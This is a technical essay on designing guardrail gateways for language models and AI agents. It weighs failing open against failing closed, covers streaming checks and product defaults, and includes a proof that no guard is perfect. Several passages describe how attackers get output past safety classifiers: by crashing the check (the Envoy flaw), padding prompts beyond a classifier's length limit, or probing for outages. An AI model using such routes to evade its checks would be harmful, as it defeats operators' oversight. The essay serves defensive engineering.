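The availability argument for failing open is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that over the 8,760 hours in a year, the bank's assistant works 99.9 percent of the time, its output check works 99.5 percent of the time, and their failures are independent.

If the gateway fails closed, customers get answers only when both the model (99.9 percent availability) and the check (99.5 percent) are working, which is about 99.4 percent of the time. The assistant is then down for about 52 hours a year, mostly because of the check. If the gateway fails open, the assistant is down for about 9 hours a year and runs unchecked for about 44.

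Each additional check that can stop a request adds to the total downtime. Ten such checks in a row would leave the service down for about 18 days a year. This helps explain why operators of large cloud services, where one request may depend on many smaller services, are reluctant to let each smaller service stop traffic.

A second check can reduce or increase downtime, depending on how the gateway uses it. If the second check is a backup that takes over when the first fails, the gateway lacks a verdict only when both are down. If they fail independently, that happens 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. The fail-closed design is then down for about 9 hours a year, almost the same as the fail-open design. But if the two checks look for different things and both must approve each reply, the fail-closed design is down for about 96 hours a year.

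| Arrangement | Hours down a year, fail-closed | Hours down a year, fail-open | Hours a year with a check missing, fail-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 52.5 | 8.8 | 43.8 |
| One check and an independent backup | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| The same, if 5 percent of failures disable both | 11 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| Two different checks, both required | 96 | 8.8 | 87, including 0.2 with neither |

A working backup removes most of the conflict between safety and availability, and building one is often more useful than a long debate about whether to fail open or closed. But the backup has to be a different program from the primary, or at least receive its updates at a different time. Google had copies of Service Control in every region, and they all crashed on the same policy within a short time of each other.

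### When to fail closed

The hours alone can't settle which setting is better, because an hour without service and an hour without a check do different amounts of damage. Suppose the check is down and the model is still producing replies. Let q be the share of replies that the check would have blocked, B the value of a permitted reply and H the harm of a forbidden one. If the gateway fails open, the average result for each reply is

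(1 − q) × B − q × H

If the gateway fails closed, nothing passes and the result is zero. Closing is therefore better when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × B, which is the same as

q / (1 − q) > B / H

The left side is the odds that a reply is forbidden. Suppose a permitted reply saves the bank a $2 phone call, and a forbidden one costs it $2,000 on average in compensation and repairs. B/H is then 0.001, so the gateway should fail closed if more than about one reply in 1,000 is forbidden.

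The rule does not depend on the length of the outage, because a longer outage increases the gains and losses in proportion. But a longer outage makes a wrong choice cost more. At 10,000 replies an hour, the 44 unchecked hours in the example cover about 440,000 replies. Failing open is then worth about $700,000 a year more than failing closed if one reply in 5,000 is forbidden, but about $880,000 a year less if one in 500 is.

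The rule fits most of Google and Cloudflare's choices. Bot scoring should fail open because a bot that reads a public web page usually does little harm, while a website that turns away all its visitors loses a lot. H is much larger for logins to a company's internal applications, so failing closed makes sense there. The values also differ between customers, since bots can do more harm to a shop that sells scarce concert tickets than to a news site. This supports the plan Cloudflare described in December 2025 to let customers choose whether some services fail open or closed.

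B is smaller than it first appears if people can wait. A customer who gets the same answer 10 minutes later may not need to phone the bank. But if the answer is urgent, as when a customer needs to stop a fraudulent payment, B can be much larger than $2.

Estimating q from the check's own record can be misleading, because some of the replies it blocks are harmless. In the test of Uber's classifier, it wrongly blocked 3.6 percent of legitimate messages. With the same error rates on traffic in which only one message in 1,000 was forbidden, it would block about 3.7 percent of all messages, and only about one in 39 of those would be forbidden. A team that treated every blocked message as a $2,000 loss would greatly overstate the danger of failing open. The team should either use the true share of forbidden messages for q or average H over everything the check blocks, including false alarms.

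Under the same rule, a fail-stale design can let a gateway keep running when it would otherwise have to stop. Suppose 1 percent of the bank's replies are forbidden. That is ten times the threshold, so the gateway should fail closed if it has no check at all. But if yesterday's rules still run and catch 95 percent of what today's rules would catch, only about one in 2,000 of the replies that pass is forbidden. That is below the threshold, so the bank does better to keep running under the old rules.

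### When attackers cause the outage

This assumes that q stays the same when the check goes down. That is reasonable if the users are ordinary customers who don't know about the outage, but attackers have a reason to wait for one. In the bank's example, with 10,000 replies an hour and one in 5,000 forbidden, about two forbidden replies an hour would normally pass during an outage. Failing open becomes the wrong choice at about ten an hour. An attacker would need to obtain eight more each hour to reach that threshold, and a simple script could obtain many times that number. H would probably rise too, since an attacker would ask for the most damaging material first.

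Attackers may have little trouble noticing an outage. They can send a request that the check normally blocks and see whether they get an answer. On a service such as Azure OpenAI, which marks unfiltered text in the response data, anyone with direct access to that data can read the mark.

An attacker who can make the check fail does not need to wait for it to fail on its own. GitHub's *GHSA gq3v vvhj 96j6* describes a flaw in Envoy that let a client do this by connecting in a way that made Envoy send an invalid query to the authorisation service. The query failed, and if `failure_mode_allow` was true, Envoy let the client's request through without authorisation. If the setting was false, Envoy refused only that client's request. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.29.1 and in updates to three older versions, according to Vulners' *OSV:CVE 2024 23324*.

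In an attack like this, the check keeps working for everyone else, so an operator who watches only for outages would see nothing unusual. Average figures for q don't apply, because nearly every request that fails this way comes from someone who wanted it to fail. Model gateways can have similar weaknesses. Uber's classifier, for example, can't process prompts longer than 4,096 tokens. If a gateway with such a limit failed open, an attacker could get any prompt past the check by adding enough padding.

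Designers can reduce this risk by treating a single failed check differently from a general outage. If the check fails on one request but handles others normally, the request itself is a likely cause, and the gateway should block it. If the check fails on everything, the gateway can fail open or closed depending on the values of q, B and H, with q set high enough to allow for attackers. This separation is imperfect because an attacker who finds text that crashes the classifier can send it repeatedly until the whole check is down.

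A gateway can also fail open for a few minutes and then close if the check has not recovered. Customers would not notice most short faults, and attackers waiting for an outage would have little time to find and use it. The time limit helps much less against attackers who cause the outage themselves, because they can prepare their requests in advance.

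## Output gateways for language models: construction and failure settings

Suppose the bank decides that its chat assistant should fail closed, because attackers could exploit an outage of its classifier. Even if the bank sets the error handler to "block", unchecked text can still reach a customer through a route that has no check, or under an approval that the classifier gave to different text.

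### Closing the other routes

The customer should receive model output only through the gateway. NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM*, a guide to connecting its checking service to the LiteLLM gateway, warns that traffic sent directly to a model provider bypasses the check. The bank can keep the provider's key in the gateway, as PayPal does, and set its firewall to block all other machines from connecting to the provider. If the bank runs the model itself, the model's server should accept connections only from the gateway. An engineer can test this by calling the model directly from the assistant's server and confirming that the call fails.

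Some content passes through a gateway without a check. AISIX, a gateway with an open-source version, never checks files that users upload or download, whatever the failure setting, according to its documentation, *Guardrail Behavior*. Its usage records do not show that the files went unchecked. AISIX checks the request for a generated image but not the image, and it does not check the reasoning that some models write before their answer. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a classifier that receives only the text of one message, without tool calls, images or earlier turns. A fail-closed setting has no effect on content that never reaches a check, so the bank's gateway should forward only listed kinds of content and have a check for each.

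A configuration change can also let replies bypass a check. In AISIX, a check attached to one model does not run when an application sends its request to a group that contains the model. If the bank's engineers group the model with a backup for outages but leave the check attached only to the original model, replies requested through the group go out unchecked.

An empty list of checks is dangerous for a similar reason. If a gateway releases text that passes every check on its list, it will release everything when the list is empty, because no check can fail. Python's `all([])`, for example, returns `True`. The gateway should have a fixed list of required checks and withhold text if any of them is missing.

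### An approval for the exact text

The verdict on each block should start as "deny" and change only when an approval arrives in time for that exact text:

```
verdict = "deny"
try:
    reply = classifier.check(block, request_id, rules_version,
                             timeout=2)
    if (reply.decision == "allow"
            and reply.fingerprint == sha256(block)
            and reply.request_id == request_id
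            and reply.rules_version == rules_version):
        verdict = "allow"
except Exception:
    log("check failed")

if verdict == "allow":
    send(block)
else:
    send(FIXED_REFUSAL)
    end_reply()
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character changes the fingerprint. The classifier's service computes the fingerprint of the text it has read, and the gateway compares it with the fingerprint of the text it is about to send. The request number matters because a sentence that is acceptable in one conversation, such as one giving a customer's balance, can be forbidden in another. The version number stops the gateway from using an approval made under old rules. If the logging call also fails, the program stops before it reaches the line that sends the block.

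The two texts can differ for harmless reasons. For example, a program might insert the customer's name or translate the reply after the classifier has approved it. The fingerprints then don't match and the gateway blocks the reply, so the bank has to run such programs before the classifier.

This problem arises in AISIX when an audio transcript contains bytes that are not valid text. AISIX scans a copy with those bytes replaced, but the caller would receive the original. If a fail-closed check covers the reply, AISIX refuses to send it. For batch job results, it scans the repaired copy and does not treat the difference as a failure. It is safer to send the scanned copy. AISIX does this for streamed chat replies by rebuilding each piece from decoded text, so the caller loses anything AISIX cannot decode.

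The model must not control whether the check runs. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* documents a plugin that connects an AI agent to Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from Palo Alto Networks. The plugin fails closed by default, but it also has a "probabilistic" mode in which the model chooses whether to request a scan. The plugin rejects any configuration that combines this mode with failing closed. If the model skips the scan, whether during an outage or because an attacker gets it to, no scan fails, so nothing triggers the block.

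### Time limits and retries

If a gateway retries a check, a customer can wait longer than the time limit, because the limit applies to each attempt. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, which describes an interface for outside checks, gives the longest wait as the time limit multiplied by the number of attempts, including the first. With a five-second limit and one retry, a customer could wait 10 seconds for a check that never finishes.

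Databricks allows each check two attempts of up to 15 seconds each. Its blocking checks run in parallel, but a check that rewrites text runs after them. If the bank used both kinds on the prompt and on the reply, the checks alone could take up to 120 seconds, which is far too long for a chat.

LiteLLM resends a check if the connection breaks or the answer is late, but never if the check returned a refusal. Retrying refusals would let more forbidden messages through, because a classifier can give different answers to the same text. Uber's classifier missed 4.7 percent of forbidden messages. With that miss rate, about 25 percent would pass within six attempts, the most that LiteLLM allows, if the classifier's mistakes were independent each time. In practice a classifier would probably repeat many of its mistakes, so the increase would be smaller.

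### A fixed refusal message

The gateway should store its refusal message as fixed text, because any message the model wrote would also need to be checked. The Prisma AIRS plugin uses a fixed sentence about a security verification problem, with a request to try again. The bank's message could include the number for reporting fraud, for customers who cannot wait.

The gateway also needs to record whether it refused because of the bank's policy or because the check itself failed. Otherwise, an outage could look like a sudden rise in forbidden replies. Databricks returns different error codes for the two and names the check that failed. AISIX labels both as "blocked" in its performance data, but a second label gives the cause of a failure.

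### Testing with forbidden text

Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* advises customers to test Model Armor, Google's screening service, with a prompt that should break their rules. To test the output path, the bank could put a dummy model behind the gateway that always replies with the same forbidden passage. If a test client receives the passage, the gateway is releasing text it should block, and the bank should stop all output until someone finds the cause. Testing only the classifier would not reveal that someone had detached the check from the model or set it to record violations without blocking them.

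A fail-closed gateway refuses everything when its classifier is dead, so it can still pass this test. The test must therefore also include a harmless passage, like the health test for a lease, or confirm that the gateway reported policy as the reason for the refusal.

Engineers should also stop the classifier deliberately to see how the gateway responds, because the configuration file may not show what will happen. Fiddler, a company whose checking service connects to LiteLLM, warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept one of the failure settings without an error and then ignore it.

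### What should happen for each fault

| Fault | What happens to the output | What else must happen |
|---|---|---|
| The check exceeds its time limit | The gateway withholds the block and sends the fixed refusal | The gateway discards any approval that arrives later |
| The check raises an error | The gateway withholds the block and sends the fixed refusal | The gateway records a failed check, not a policy violation |
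| The verdict is empty or unreadable | The gateway withholds the block and sends the fixed refusal | The gateway saves the verdict for engineers and does not guess its meaning |
| The classifier is dead | The gateway refuses every reply unless a backup classifier takes over | The gateway alerts an engineer and stops sending new prompts to the model |
| The gateway is dead | Nothing reaches the customer from the model, and the application shows its own stored message | The application does not call the provider directly, and a restarted gateway begins with no approvals |
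| The policy file is missing or unreadable | The gateway uses its last good copy if that copy is recent enough, and otherwise refuses every reply | The gateway alerts an engineer and does not treat a missing file as an empty list of rules |

A strict rule for unreadable verdicts can cause many spurious stops when the classifier is a language model, because it may wrap its verdict in extra prose. Databricks' gateway searches such a reply for the structured verdict and blocks the request only if it can't extract one. This is reasonable as long as the search looks for one exact format, because a search for the word "allow" would also accept "I cannot allow this".

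Permissions can also cause a fault. A classifier that a customer sets up in Databricks runs with the permissions of the employee who owns it. If that employee loses access to the underlying model, for example after changing jobs, every check fails and the gateway blocks every request, which would shut down the bank's assistant.

### Streaming and held-back text

Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, the gateway checks blocks of 100 tokens, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. The first block then takes 2 seconds to write and 0.2 seconds to check. If the gateway holds each block until its check is finished, the customer sees the first words after 2.2 seconds and never receives unchecked text.

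If the gateway sends the text immediately and checks each block afterwards, the first words appear almost at once. But the customer has all 100 tokens of a block before the check begins, and another 10 arrive during the check. If a forbidden passage comes at the start of the block, the customer therefore receives about 110 tokens before the gateway can stop the reply.

For a block of b tokens, a model that writes r tokens a second and a check that takes c seconds, the two costs are

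delay before the first words when text is held = b / r + c

tokens exposed when the check comes afterwards = b + r × c

Smaller blocks reduce both costs but require more checks. The table applies the formulas to a reply of 600 tokens.

| Tokens in each block | First words, if the gateway holds text | Tokens exposed, if it checks afterwards | Checks for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 seconds | 30 | 30 |
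| 50 | 1.2 seconds | 60 | 12 |
| 100 | 2.2 seconds | 110 | 6 |
| 200 | 4.2 seconds | 210 | 3 |
| 600 (the whole reply) | 12.2 seconds | 600 | 1 |

With 20-token blocks, holding text until it is checked delays the first words by only 0.6 seconds, so sending unchecked text is much harder to justify. The delay does not build up, because each check finishes before the model has written the next block. If the gateway releases each block as soon as it passes its check, the whole reply ends only 0.2 seconds late. Blocks of fewer than 10 tokens would take less time to write than to check, so a queue would form unless several checks ran at once.

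Block sizes vary widely between products. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* gives 50 tokens as an example and notes that smaller blocks allow quicker rejection but need more calls. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default of 50 characters for agents on its Bedrock service. That is roughly 12 tokens of English, so a 600-token reply would need about 50 checks.

Each additional check is another chance to stop a reply by mistake. If one check in 1,000 exceeds its time limit, independently of the others, a gateway that checks 100-token blocks will cut off about 0.6 percent of 600-token replies, and one that checks 20-token blocks will cut off about 3 percent. The classifier's false alarms add up in the same way, although errors on neighbouring blocks are probably correlated.

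A small block also gives the classifier less context. To compensate, the gateway can include the last 50 tokens of earlier text with each new block, as NVIDIA's software does by default. Because the classifier rereads those tokens, it processes a total of about 2,000 tokens for a 600-token reply with 20-token blocks, and 850 with 100-token blocks.

This context may arrive too late to prevent a leak. Suppose an account number is split across two blocks. The classifier approves the first block, which contains only half the number, and the gateway releases it. The classifier then sees the whole number and rejects the second block, but the customer already has the first half. To avoid this, the gateway can hold the last few tokens of each approved block until the classifier has checked the next one.

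Holding text and checking it afterwards differ most when a check hangs. If the gateway holds text, a 10-second time limit makes the customer wait longer but exposes no unchecked text. If it keeps sending text while it waits, the customer receives the 100 tokens in the block and another 500 during those 10 seconds, which is the whole 600-token reply. A gateway that checks afterwards must therefore either use a much shorter time limit or pause the stream whenever a verdict is late.

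Microsoft (2023) offered a filter that checked text after it was sent, but limited the feature to approved customers and warned that some harmful passages might reach users before the filter caught them. The corresponding mode of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails does not support masking sensitive information. A gateway can stop the rest of a reply, but it cannot mask an account number that the user has already received.

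Holding text requires memory, so several AISIX checks limit how much they hold. Operators can set the limit, which is 262,144 bytes by default, and AISIX blocks longer replies unless the operator chooses otherwise. At about four bytes a token, the default is roughly 65,000 tokens, or 22 minutes of writing at 50 tokens a second. A chat reply would rarely reach it, but a long automated job might.

### What the products do by default

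Makers disagree about what should happen when a check fails. As of April 2026, Microsoft still documented that Azure OpenAI's filter fails open, and advised developers to look for the error object that marks unfiltered replies. The bank's gateway could withhold every marked reply, but a reply that passes all the filters carries no moderation details, so the gateway would have to treat the absence of an error as approval. The bank would do better to add its own check that returns an explicit "allow".

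Google's Model Armor handles screening failures differently in two Google products. On the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which developers use to build applications, Google Cloud skips the screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in that region. But if the customer's own screening template is missing from the region, the request fails. In the Gemini Enterprise app, administrators can choose what happens when screening fails. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*, the app blocks all interactions if a configuration sent through the API leaves this choice undefined. In the web console, administrators who want blocking have to turn off a switch that allows interactions during a failure, so the saved setting is worth checking. Google does not count blocked queries as downtime under its service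 guarantee, so the guarantee does not compensate customers for queries blocked unnecessarily.

By default, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails holds streamed text until it has scanned it, so the text would presumably stay held if the scan failed. AWS's streaming guide does not specify what happens if the guardrail service fails, so a customer who depends on this behaviour would need to test it.

Databricks, LiteLLM and AISIX all block by default when a check doesn't return a usable verdict. Databricks' documentation, updated in May 2026, lists failed calls, timeouts and verdicts that the gateway cannot parse. LiteLLM has one setting for an unreachable check and a broader one for any error. Its stated reason for the closed default is that a guardrail is usually a security control. AISIX changed its default for prompts from open to closed in version 0.11.0, so the same configuration file can behave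 differently after an upgrade. AISIX's keyword and personal-data checks also used to ignore the `fail_open` setting but now follow it, so an old line that had no effect can start letting unreadable content through.

| Product | When a check cannot complete | Whether the customer can change this | What can still pass unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Azure OpenAI content filtering | The reply completes, with an error object | No setting described | Any reply during an outage |
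| Google Cloud: Model Armor on the Agent Platform | The request continues | No setting described | Any reply during an outage, and attached documents at any time |
| Google Cloud: Model Armor in the Gemini Enterprise app | The app blocks all interactions if the setting is undefined | Yes | Any reply during an outage, if the administrator allows it |
| AWS: Bedrock Guardrails | Not specified in the streaming guide | Not specified | Text sent before the scan finishes, if the customer chooses that mode |
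| Databricks: Unity AI Gateway | The gateway blocks the request | Only by putting the check in log mode | Tool calls, images and the model's reasoning |
| LiteLLM: interface for outside checks | The gateway blocks the request | Yes | Text that the outside service approves by mistake or after an internal failure |
| *Guardrail Behavior*: AISIX | The gateway blocks the request or reply | Yes, separately for prompts and replies with most checks | Files, generated images and the model's reasoning |

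The products in this table that fail open are part of platforms that sell access to models, while the three that clearly fail closed are gateways that customers add for control. A platform has a strong commercial reason to keep returning replies. But the sample is small, and Google uses both settings across its two products.

LiteLLM's closed default does not cover failures within the external service. Fiddler has its own setting for internal checks that time out or return an error, and that setting is open by default. Unless the customer changes it, Fiddler's service can presumably send LiteLLM a normal approval for text it did not finish checking. LiteLLM would then release the text because it received no error.

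The names of settings can also mislead. In OpenAI's guardrail library, the default "Fail-Safe Mode" continues when a guardrail fails to run, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults". OpenAI's documentation calls the strict alternative "Fail-Secure Mode", so an engineer choosing by name could easily pick the wrong one.

Most of these products can also record violations without blocking them, so a team can measure false alarms before it enforces a new rule. In Databricks' version, called log mode, a check that fails or times out lets the text through silently. Google's command for applying Model Armor across a project on the Agent Platform sets a record-only mode by default, so the customer has to turn on blocking separately.

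### Why no guardrail can enforce every policy perfectly

Even if a gateway follows every step above, its classifier can still make mistakes. Better engineering can reduce these mistakes, but for some policies it cannot eliminate them. Amer, Kinczel and Long proved this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), using results from the theory of computation from the 1930s.

A policy is a set B of forbidden texts. A guard is a program F that takes a prompt u and an output w and always finishes, returning 1 to block the output or 0 to pass it. The guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some program can determine in finite time whether any given text is forbidden. The theorem is that, if the model can produce any finite text in response to some prompt, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

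One direction is simple. If a program can decide the policy, it can serve as the guard.

For the other direction, suppose an exact guard F exists and someone wants to know whether a text w is forbidden. They search through all combinations of prompts and random choices until they find one that makes the model produce w. The search must end, because the model can produce every text. If the prompt it finds is π(w), they run the guard on that prompt and text. The text is permitted exactly when

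F(π(w), w) = 0

The search and the guard together always give the right answer in finite time, so the policy is decidable. An undecidable policy therefore has no exact guard.

A guard for an undecidable policy must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, someone could list them and correct each one, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. For the same reason, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

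Some useful policies are undecidable. For example, the bank may want to forbid any program that would delete customer records when run. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P in isolation, where it cannot affect the records, and then deletes the records if P finishes. The policy forbids the new program exactly when P finishes, so a perfect guard could determine whether any program will finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. By contrast, a list of banned phrases is decidable, because a program can search the text for each phrase.

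A perfect guard is still possible under the theorem for a model that stops at 600 tokens. Such a model can produce only a finite number of replies, so the guard could in principle be a table with a verdict for each one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table would need about 10^3000 entries. A much simpler guard may exist for a particular system, but no single method can build one for every maximum reply length.

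The theorem also sets no minimum on the average error rate. For any pattern of use, a finite set of texts covers, say, 99.9 percent of what the model writes. A guard that judges those texts correctly and blocks everything else would pass nothing forbidden and wrongly block less than 0.1 percent of replies. The error rate of Uber's classifier is therefore not a consequence of the theorem.

A low average error rate gives little protection against attackers, who look for the rare errors. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that an attack succeeds and λ is the smallest loss from a successful attack. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, one attack in 10 succeeds and each success costs the bank at least $2,000, the expected loss is at least 20 cents per use.

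They also dispute that blocking more text is always safer, since a guard that blocks too much may withhold a warning, a remedy or evidence that the policy itself is wrong. This objection is fair and also applies to fail-closed gateways, but it is an ethical argument and does not follow from the proof.

### Why a time limit needs a default

Suppose a guard tests each program by running it in isolation and watching for an attempt to delete records. If the program tries to delete them, the guard eventually detects the attempt and blocks the program. But if the program is harmless and never finishes, the guard waits forever.

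A time limit makes the test finish but changes the policy. Amer and colleagues point out that a rule against performing an action within a stated number of steps is decidable, because the guard can run the program for that many steps. However, no computable formula can give a step limit long enough for every program. If one did, the guard could run each program up to its limit and decide the original policy, which is impossible.

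Whatever limit the gateway sets, some harmful programs and some harmless ones will reach it without showing any sign of harm. The gateway cannot classify these programs, so it has to apply a default. An "allow" default releases programs that do harm later, while a "deny" default rejects harmless programs that run past the limit. A longer limit can reduce the number of undecided cases.

This argument applies to checks that search for a definite answer. A classifier like Uber's returns its verdict after limited computation, so an undecidable policy leads to wrong verdicts rather than an endless wait. The classifier still needs a time limit and a default verdict, because it can crash or the network can lose its reply.

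The bank can get a stronger guarantee by controlling actions instead of text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly if it sees every action and can stop each one beforehand. The bank can't always tell from a program's code whether it will try to delete customer records, but its database can block every deletion. This advantage disappears when the banned action is sending a certain kind of text, because the monitor then has to judge the text as a guard does.

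## Evidence from AI agent software on failing open and failing closed

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and acts on its replies, for example by running a command or changing a booking. At each point where the program calls the model, known as a call site, its developers have to decide what happens if the reply is missing or unusable. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems.

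The systems contain 13.4 million lines of code and include coding agents, personal assistants and trading tools. About 48 percent of their model outputs determine what the program does next or run as code. In 73 percent of those cases, no person sees the output before it takes effect, so nobody can catch what a faulty check lets through.

### Deriving the expected checks without the code

Reading a program's code shows which checks it has, but not which ones are missing. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a list of the checks each call site should have, written independently of the code. They used four AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and controlled what each one could see.

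One agent read the code and described the job the model does there, but not how the program does it. For a payment check at the bank, the description might be "decide whether this payment complies with the bank's rules". Another agent saw only this description. It listed ways the job could go wrong and proposed constraints to prevent them. It kept a constraint only if it could give an example of a failure that would happen without it, the constraint rejected no legitimate behaviour, and no other constraint covered the same failure. The constraints it kept form the call site's expected contract.

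A separate agent, which never saw the expected contract, listed the constraints that the code enforces. The last agent compared the two lists and judged whether the code satisfied each expected constraint, covered it only partly, enforced it too late or too weakly, omitted it, or conflicted with it. The verdict was "conflicting" if the code allowed what the constraint forbids, such as making a payment after receiving an unreadable reply.

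Three of the researchers checked the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments in all. Those reviewing the expected contracts had no access to the code. The main risk in this method is that the job description repeats the code's omissions, because its writer has read the code. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as too close to the code, but excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The expected contracts are still judgments about what a program should do, and other reviewers might have drawn up somewhat different ones.

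### Many checks, few complete contracts

Although 82 percent of call sites had code that checked something before the call and something after it, the code fell short on 63 percent of the 2,699 expected constraints. Only 26 of the 492 scorable call sites, or 5.3 percent, met their whole contract, and the median call site met a third of it.

The strict standard helps explain the 5.3 percent figure. A typical job had four expected constraints. If each had an independent 37 percent chance of being satisfied, only about 2 percent of jobs would satisfy all four. A call site that misses one minor constraint also counts the same as one that misses them all. The 63 percent figure describes the code better, and more than half of it consists of partial checks, which cover only some values, conditions or paths.

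Checks on the model's reply were inadequate most often, at 72 percent. Programs usually checked a reply's format, and less often whether its content was acceptable, such as whether the model had chosen an available tool. Among call sites that steer the program, 5.8 percent met their whole contract, hardly better than the rest.

### How a failed check becomes an approval

Weng and colleagues sorted the gaps between expected and actual checks into ten patterns. One is fail-open handling, in which code that should reject an invalid reply instead substitutes a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. This pattern accounts for only 146 of the 1,697 gaps (about 9 percent), at 128 call sites in 30 systems, but it includes 57 of the 130 conflicting verdicts.

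The definition covers any default, including cautious ones, so 146 is not a count of safety checks that let harmful actions through. In JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, a reply without a "yes" leads to no tool call. This may be poor design, but it stops an action instead of allowing one.

STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, shows how one check can fail in both directions. It asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." with a reason. In simplified form, the code is:

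```
try:
    reply = model(question)
    if reply.startswith("No"):
        return "rejected"
except Exception:
    return "rejected"
return "approved"
```

If the call to the model raises an error, STORM rejects the topic. But if the model answers "no" in lower case, or declines to answer, STORM approves the topic because the reply does not start with "No". A developer who tested this check by disconnecting the model would conclude that it fails closed. Testing for "Yes." instead of "No" would fix the fault, because STORM would then reject the topic if the reply was unexpected. Saltzer and Schroeder's default denial rests on the same reasoning.

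The most serious example is in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. Its optional policy enforcer asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If its reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the enforcer returns "allow". If the tool has no policy, the enforcer checks the call against an empty policy. Five of the six paths through this code end in approval, and the enforcer can refuse a call only after receiving a readable reply.

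Gemini CLI also has two later guards that block a tool call if a checker raises an error. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder and the request to the model times out. The enforcer catches the timeout and returns an ordinary "allow". The later guards receive no error, so they don't block the deletion. A third guard of the same kind would not help, because this approval looks the same as a real one. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to pass the error on or return a separate value meaning "no verdict".

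It is unclear whether Google has fixed this fault. Weng and colleagues studied one version of each program and do not report a fix for the enforcer. They sent developers patches for 38 faults they had triggered, but the enforcer's fault was probably not among them, because the enforcer is optional and their screening rules excluded faults that need a non-default setting.

Gemini CLI also has a policy engine that applies fixed rules and handles some failures differently. If a rule requires the user's approval for a tool and no user is present, Gemini CLI refuses to run the tool, according to its *Policy engine*. But it ignores an administrator's system-wide rules if the folder that holds them fails a security check. This keeps an intruder's rules from taking effect, but a mistake in the folder's permissions could also disable a ban that the administrator relies on.

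### How often failing open helps an attacker

Most of the gaps could not lead to harm. Weng and colleagues counted a gap as exploitable only if the fault existed in the code, a real entry point reached it, an attacker or a model error could produce a bad value, and the program would act on that value without another check. They call this sequence a threat chain. It was complete for 290 gaps, including 23 of the 146 fail-open ones.

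The researchers then asked whether each attack would still work if the missing constraint were in place. For 22 of the 23 fail-open gaps, the attack would have worked just as well, and for the other, the constraint would have narrowed the attack without stopping it. But where a program failed to check whether a proposed action was permitted, adding that check would have stopped or narrowed the attack in 23 of 26 cases.

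The likely reason is that an attacker who can influence a model's reply wants it to be well formed, so the program will act on it. Such an attack does not rely on code that mishandles empty or garbled replies. A team with limited time would therefore do better to check each proposed action against a list of permitted ones than to look for permissive error handlers.

This result may understate the danger of failing open. The screening excluded optional features, but safety checks are often optional, as the Gemini CLI enforcer is. The study also focused on harmful replies from a model, so it did not test an attacker who waits until the checking service is down and no reply arrives.

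Some checks made the right decision but had no effect. In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy engine refused a malicious click in every test, but the code that carries out clicks did not check for refusals. The attack succeeded in four of five runs, and setting the policy engine to fail closed would not have prevented it, because that code would have missed those refusals too.

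### Gates that fail open when they crash

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) chose to fail open in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They worked with a customer-service agent that can change bookings at a simulated airline. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, so the agent can cancel a non-refundable ticket without an error. In 78 percent of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported a problem.

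The gates are short programs, with no model, that compare a proposed change with the booking records and the airline's rules before the tool runs. If a gate crashes, the system records the error and lets the change proceed, so that bugs in the gates do not block valid work. This is a reasonable choice for an experiment that adds gates to a system without any, because the agent can then do only what it could already do before the gate was added.

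Four gates raised the task completion rate of an agent running on GPT-4o mini from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 attempts. In a repeat with 750 new attempts, the rate rose from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate blocked a forbidden change that would have made the task fail. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the completion rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

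But failing open did not prevent false blocks. Reddy and colleagues took the changes that five candidate gates blocked and compared them with the correct solution to each task.

| What the gate checks | Changes blocked | Correctly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer may cancel | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Whether the agent has read the record first | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
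| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

About 20 percent of the blocks were wrong, and the baggage gate caused most of these errors. Crashes cannot have caused any of them, because a crashed gate lets the change through. The gates ran normally and wrongly blocked the changes. A team that wants to avoid blocking valid work therefore has to test its gates' decisions, whether the gates are set to fail open or closed.

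The researchers also say the gates guarantee that a known forbidden change is blocked whenever the rule applies. Because the gates fail open, this guarantee holds only if the gate doesn't crash. If an unusual booking record made the cancellation gate crash, a customer with such a booking could cancel it against the rules every time. The researchers do not report how often a gate crashed, so readers cannot tell how much this exception matters or how much valid work failing open saved.

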